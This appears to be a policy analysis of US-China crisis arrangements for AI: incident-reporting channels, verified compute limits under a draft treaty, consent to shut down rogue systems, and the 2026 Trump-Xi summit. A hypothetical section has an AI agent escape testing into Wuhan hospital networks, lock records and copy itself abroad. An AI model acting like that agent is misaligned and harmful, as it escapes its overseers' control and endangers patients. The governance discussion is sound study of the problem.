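Triolo's and Chan's tests would produce warnings at different times. Under Triolo's test, Washington would report an intrusion before it caused damage, when Chinese engineers could still prevent some of it. But officials would also report many harmless intrusions and admit to some that China had not noticed. Chan's test would reserve the line for serious cases, but by the time a hospital shuts down, its government already knows something is wrong. The two governments could combine the tests by reporting any unauthorised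 entry into a short list of places, such as hospitals, power grids and military networks, and only serious harm elsewhere.

Neither test works if the government doesn't know what its companies' agents are doing. Triolo thinks each country first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents, as well as technical staff to run the channel, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

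Incident reporting is currently slow for this purpose. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a California state office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. That office also has no direct channel to the Chinese government.

Companies will hesitate to report quickly if an early guess could bring lawsuits or a ban on their product. A government could accept a short first report and later corrections, and promise not to use honest mistakes in the report as evidence against the company. It would also have to protect trade secrets before it passed anything to a rival. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it survives depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

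### A hospital network in Wuhan

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in the winter of 2027, and the agent escapes into a network that six hospitals in Wuhan share. It is 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Wuhan and 8 p.m. on Monday in Washington.

| Time in Wuhan | Without a working channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | The agent locks records of patients and drugs | The same |
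| 10 a.m. | Surgeons postpone operations, and the hospitals call the police | The same |
| 1 p.m. | Investigators trace the intrusion to the company's servers | They do the same, and a Chinese duty officer sends the server addresses to Washington and asks for an explanation |
| 2 p.m. | The Foreign Ministry calls the US embassy, whose staff truthfully reply that they know of no such operation | An American duty officer wakes the company's night contact, who finds the agent and stops it |
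| 3.30 p.m. | A patient dies while moving to another hospital | A patient dies in the same way; Washington confirms that the agent was American and sends instructions for unlocking the records |
| 6 p.m. | State television reports an American attack | Most records are back; Xi's advisers have the company's first activity logs |
| 11 p.m. | Chinese hackers shut down the company's service | Beijing demands compensation and postpones any retaliation while its specialists check the logs |
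| 4 a.m. Wednesday | Engineers looking for the cause of the shutdown find the agent, and the company tells the US government | Specialists from both countries compare their records |

Without the channel, Washington would learn the truth 19 hours after the agent entered the network. By then, Beijing would have accused Washington on television and retaliated. Chinese leaders would have to either admit that they had retaliated for an accident or insist that it was an attack.

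The channel helps here because Beijing uses it to ask a question at 1 p.m. The company had not noticed its own agent, so Washington had nothing to report until Beijing asked. Bessent's description covers only a government that volunteers news about its models. The 1971 agreement also let either side ask about an unexplained incident, and an AI channel would need to allow that too. To answer, Washington would need someone at each large AI company who picks up the phone at midnight, and the legal power to demand a reply.

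The second outcome could still go wrong. Suppose Washington reports at 3.30 p.m. that the agent has stopped, but a copy of it disables a seventh hospital at 5 p.m. Beijing may conclude that the first message was a lie. Washington could reduce that risk by stating which machines the company had and had not checked, and when it would send the next message. The patient's death would also put Xi under pressure to respond whatever Washington said. If Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan that day, his advisers might not wait for the logs before recommending a response.

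### Could a false notice hide an attack?

A government could attack deliberately and then report that an agent had escaped. The victim might wait for logs while the attack continued.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese analysts think an accident and an attack equally likely before any message arrives. They expect Washington to report 90 percent of accidents in time and to send a false notice in 30 percent of attacks. Out of 100 incidents, they would expect 45 honest notices and 15 false ones, so a notice would raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 75 percent. If Washington were just as likely to send a notice after an attack as after an accident, a notice would leave the probability at 50 percent.

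The same numbers show a danger in setting up a channel before companies report promptly. Among the cases with no notice, the analysts would expect 5 accidents and 35 attacks, so they would put the probability of an accident at only 12.5 percent. But Washington may be silent because the company has told it nothing. If American companies actually reported only 30 percent of accidents in time, half of the silent cases would be accidents. Beijing would then mistake Washington's ignorance of an accident for evidence of an attack, and might be calmer with no channel.

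A victim can limit what an attacker gains from sending a false notice. It can delay retaliation for a day after receiving a notice while it keeps blocking the intruder and repairing its systems. It can also ask for things that an attacker would not want to give, such as a working way to stop the agent and the company's original logs. But a saboteur who needed only two hours of disruption could hand over the means of stopping the agent afterward, and could forge the logs.

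Lying about accidents is harder when governments report them repeatedly, because the other side can check the earlier reports against its own networks. A government that had honestly reported twenty minor accidents would have such a record to point to if an agent disabled a missile warning radar, unlike a government reporting an accident for the first time.

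## What could states agree before a crisis?

Even a well-used warning channel leaves each government free to decide alone whether to attack a foreign AI project. Governments could limit that freedom in advance by promising not to attack certain sites, accepting limits on AI development that the other side can check, consenting to the shutdown of out-of-control systems, or agreeing on how to act against a state that breaks the rules.

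| Agreement | What each side must reveal | How a breach would come to light | Route to escalation it narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to attack listed sites | Where the sites are | At once after a bombing, perhaps never after covert sabotage | An attack on something the other side considers vital |
| Verified limits on development | Where its chips are and what they are doing | Inspections, power use, spying and whistleblowers | Preventive attack out of fear of a hidden lead |
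| Advance consent to shutdown | Contact points and the records of the affected machines | The system is still running after the deadline | A clash with the host over emergency action |
| Agreed enforcement | The evidence against the violator | Someone acts without following the agreed steps | A limited penalty that the target mistakes for the start of a war |

### Sites that nobody may attack

On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan each promised not to take part, directly or indirectly, in any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. Every January 1 since 1992, they have exchanged lists giving the latitude and longitude of those sites. The exchanges continued in January 2000, months after the two countries fought a war in Kargil, and in January 2026, less than eight months after four days of missile and drone attacks on each other. Neither country is known to have attacked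 a listed site.

The promise may have done little to prevent attacks, since both countries have nuclear weapons and fallout from a bombed reactor could drift back across the border. Each government also chooses which sites to list, and in 1992 each reportedly left out an enrichment plant. Still, the agreement takes almost no effort to keep, and neither air force can claim that it did not know a listed site was nuclear.

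Destroying a data centre releases no radioactive fallout, so a rival has less reason of its own to spare one than to spare a nuclear plant. A list of the largest sites would reveal little, since satellites can already photograph them, but a list of smaller sites could guide an attacker to buildings it had not noticed.

In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not conduct cyber operations that breach their legal obligations and damage critical infrastructure serving the public. The norm is voluntary and doesn't list the infrastructure it covers, so each state decides what counts as critical. Britain, for example, added data centres in 2024. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report in December 2015. That same month, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and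 American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

A list of protected sites could include data centres with military users, since the Indian-Pakistani agreement covers reactors and enrichment plants whatever their purpose. But if a listed data centre were safe even in wartime, an army would have a strong reason to move its targeting software there, and its enemy probably wouldn't accept the list. A promise that applied only in peacetime would avoid much of this problem, because the law of armed conflict would determine which sites were lawful targets once war began. In a crisis like the imagined one around Taiwan, however, the two sides might disagree about whether war had begun, and so about whether the promise still applied.

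A promise not to commit covert sabotage is harder to verify, because the victim may never learn that the other side broke it. The closest American-Chinese precedent is Xi's 2015 agreement with President Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. Security companies recorded fewer Chinese intrusions afterward, but the decline had begun the year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A promise to spare AI projects would be easiest to verify for bombing, but that is already the kind of attack a nuclear power is least likely to risk against another.

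### Limits that the other side can check

Verified limits on AI development could reduce the fear of a rival's decisive lead, which a promise not to attack does not address. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed one such limit, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI published a much fuller text in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted each article of a treaty led by the United States and China. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone, so they want a halt that might last decades, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

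The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, so the limit is below what companies were already using in 2025. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building. Each government would register these groups within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead.

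Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate they would need 100 weeks to reach the banned level, so a single small cluster hidden from monitoring poses little danger. But a hundred such clusters, costing about $50 million in all, could reach it in a week if their owner linked them efficiently. The draft therefore also restricts research into training models across scattered sites.

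A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in less than three hours, so a register updated every 90 days would not reveal the breach. Inspectors would need continuous access, or the chips would need built-in devices to report their use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices secure enough to resist covert tampering by a state.

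Monitoring can show where large groups of chips are and how much power they draw. With inspectors present, it may also show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. It cannot show what a new model will be able to do, so Scher and colleagues use computing power, which inspectors can measure, as a substitute for capability.

Better methods make a limit on chips less useful every year. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, one chip could do after three years what once took 27, and the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip to give the same protection. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or trainable with less computation. Governments would check this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in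 some organisations. Leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could keep track of many of the most important people. This is still the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers developing a new idea on ordinary computers are harder to detect than a data centre, which gives off heat.

Even imperfect inspections could change a government's decision about war. In the earlier hypothetical example of a preventive strike, the government would attack if the risk of major escalation was below 2.5 percent. If inspections lowered its estimate of the chance of dominance from 20 to 5 percent, it would attack only if the escalation risk was below 0.25 percent. Inspections would also partly address the objection that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction makes governments act on guesswork.

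They could also confirm a suspicion, and a government that found 20,000 undeclared chips would have a stronger reason to attack. The draft also gathers chips in known places, partly because that makes them "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". This helps if a state breaks the treaty, but it would also help an aggressor plan a first strike. Mazarr's proposal would instead disperse and defend AI sites. Governments that agreed to gather their chips would probably also want other states to promise not to attack.

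### Consent before the emergency

A host government can already invite foreigners to help shut down an out-of-control system on its territory, but in an emergency nobody may know who has the authority to do so. Shipping offers a model for settling this in advance. Under a 2004 agreement, the United States can ask Liberia, whose flag many merchant ships fly, for permission to board one suspected of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, the United States may treat its silence as consent.

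An agreement on AI would need to settle who may ask a host state to act against a system on its territory. A duty office in each government is the obvious choice, since a host could not judge requests from every company that claimed to be under attack. The host might also accept a request from the company that operates the system. Few companies would falsely claim to have lost control of their own product, so such an admission would be unusually good evidence. Without that admission, the requesting government should have to identify the machines and supply records of what they are doing to others.

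How much evidence the host needs depends on what it has to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving an out-of-control system running would do 20 units of harm, and that disconnecting the machines would prevent this but do 1 unit of harm itself. The host should disconnect them if it thinks the request has more than a 5 percent chance of being right. If its only option were to erase the machines, which would do 10 units of harm, it should be more than 50 percent sure. An agreement could therefore require disconnection within an hour on modest evidence, but delay erasure until specialists had studied the records.

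The host's own engineers should normally carry out the shutdown. They know which other customers use the machines, and their government would not have to explain why foreigners were giving orders in its data centres. A foreign government might be allowed to act remotely if the host did not answer by the deadline, as in the Liberian agreement. Most hosts would probably exclude hospitals, power companies and military networks from that rule.

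A government could abuse such an agreement by claiming that a rival's best model had escaped. To limit this risk, the agreement could cover only machines that were already interfering with outside systems, and make the requesting government pay for mistakes. Even so, the United States and China are unlikely to let each other treat silence as consent. They might agree to shut down their own companies' systems on request and share the records afterwards. Countries such as Kenya or Malaysia, which host many foreign customers and have fewer secrets to protect, could accept broader terms.

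The Liberian model is also limited because an AI system, unlike a ship, could copy itself to a dozen countries in two hours while officials talk. A copy could survive if even one of those countries had no agreement.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments consent to intervention before a system escapes. An international technical body could order a pause if a monitored training run produced worrying abilities or behaviour. Its head could also tighten the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

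### Who may act against a violator?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, countries would start with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. The parties would first use a dispute procedure meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions". They would also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against projects in countries outside the treaty.

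Under one definition in the draft treaty, the parties would assume that any developer that broke the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This would greatly simplify enforcement, because nobody would have to prove the developer's intent, which is the hardest thing for foreign investigators to establish. But the parties would make the same assumption about a company that miscounted its operations as about a government running a secret programme, so a dispute over a technical mistake could begin with the most serious accusation the treaty allows.

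Authorised enforcement should still be less likely to cause a war than an attack by one government acting alone. Suppose inspectors find the 20,000 undeclared chips in a country that has signed the treaty. Its government has already accepted the definition of a breach and knows roughly how the other signatories will respond. It receives the evidence and a deadline, and it can end the dispute by declaring the chips. Its neighbours have accepted the same rules, so they have less reason to fear that they will be targeted next. If a single rival bombed the building without warning, the government would have to guess the rival's aims.

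A nuclear power might still resist enforcement that it had agreed to by treaty. An earlier government would have given that consent, perhaps in calmer times, and the present leaders might see enforcement as a pretext for disarming them. They could leave the treaty and warn that they would treat any attack on their data centres as an attack on the country. Treaty authorisation would not reduce their ability to retaliate with nuclear missiles, and it could make matters worse if it persuaded the enforcing states that they could strike safely.

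The draft's voting rules reflect this problem. An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty and would need consensus for proactive decisions. So the council could not order a penalty against either country without that country's agreement.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to avoid a veto of this kind by letting any party restore UN sanctions without a new Security Council vote. Britain, France and Germany used that right in August 2025, and sanctions returned a month later. Although Iran had accepted the procedure in advance, it called the return of sanctions void, as did Russia and China.

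States have usually stopped well short of force when enforcing arms control agreements against countries that could do great harm in return. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty banned. The United States protested for years, then left the treaty in 2019.

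Those cases suggest that agreed force is believable mainly against weaker countries. The United States and China could instead agree on a short list of responses to each other's breaches that both would accept as settling the matter, such as suspending inspections or resuming a halted training run. These responses might not stop a determined violator, but neither side would mistake them for the start of a war.

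### Cheating, secrets and outsiders

Critics of any such agreement can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then built a huge secret programme to make them. Paul Nitze, who negotiated nuclear treaties for the United States, thought verification was good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator any benefit. By that test, verification of an AI agreement could miss a cluster of 50 chips and still be good enough, unless better methods made 50 chips enough to build a dangerous model. Nobody would then have time to respond.

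Inspections also expose secrets. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover on the UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. Under MIRI's draft, American inspectors could review the code and data of large Chinese training runs, which would worry Chinese officials, and American companies would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors. When Trump was asked in September about working with China on AI, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

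Scher and colleagues propose to limit leaks by having inspectors read sensitive material on site, logging what they see, and forbidding them to take data away. Military data centres could have their own, less intrusive procedures. These precautions would prevent wholesale copying, but expert inspectors could still remember useful ideas. Governments could start with inspections that only count chips and measure power, and accept that they would learn less. Scher and colleagues admit that under their treaty sensitive information could leak and the United States would give up its lead.

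Other countries could undo a bargain between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They propose offering other countries security and access to permitted AI, and denying chips to those that stay out. France or India might reasonably object to rules that two rivals had written for everyone. The draft allows more countries to join the council, though each new member would also have a veto.

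Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would not want it to sign an agreement as a state. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Countries that host foreign data centres would also need a say in any agreement, though there may be fewer such sites in future. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump said on November 20 that he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, but he had not yet discussed it with his advisers.

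### What Trump and Xi accepted in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi's commitments at their meeting on November 19, 2026, were far more modest than any of these proposals. Bessent announced the main one on CNBC the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, which would leave out many others.

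VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks contains the agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry says only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that this account mentions no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

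The commitment goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. If both armed forces kept it, software could not begin a major attack on its own. But neither side could tell whether a person on the other side had made the decision or merely pressed a button. The commitment might also not cover an automated counterattack on a foreign network if the government responsible did not consider that a major operation. It does not restrict sabotage that officials have approved.

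The "minimum guardrails" are even vaguer. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least that much, but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms. Because Trump opposes global rules, a treaty with foreign inspectors is hard to imagine while he is president.

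China's account of the meeting between Trump and Xi mentions an "action plan" for a relationship of strategic stability, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such a plan could include a promise not to attack AI sites, but neither government is known to have proposed one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how that commitment would work. The two governments had set November 27 for their next talks on AI, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and are not known to have published any result.

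In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that China and the United States discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could write such duties into its own law without admitting foreign inspectors. China could read the American rules, but would still have to rely on the US government's assurance that American companies were obeying them.
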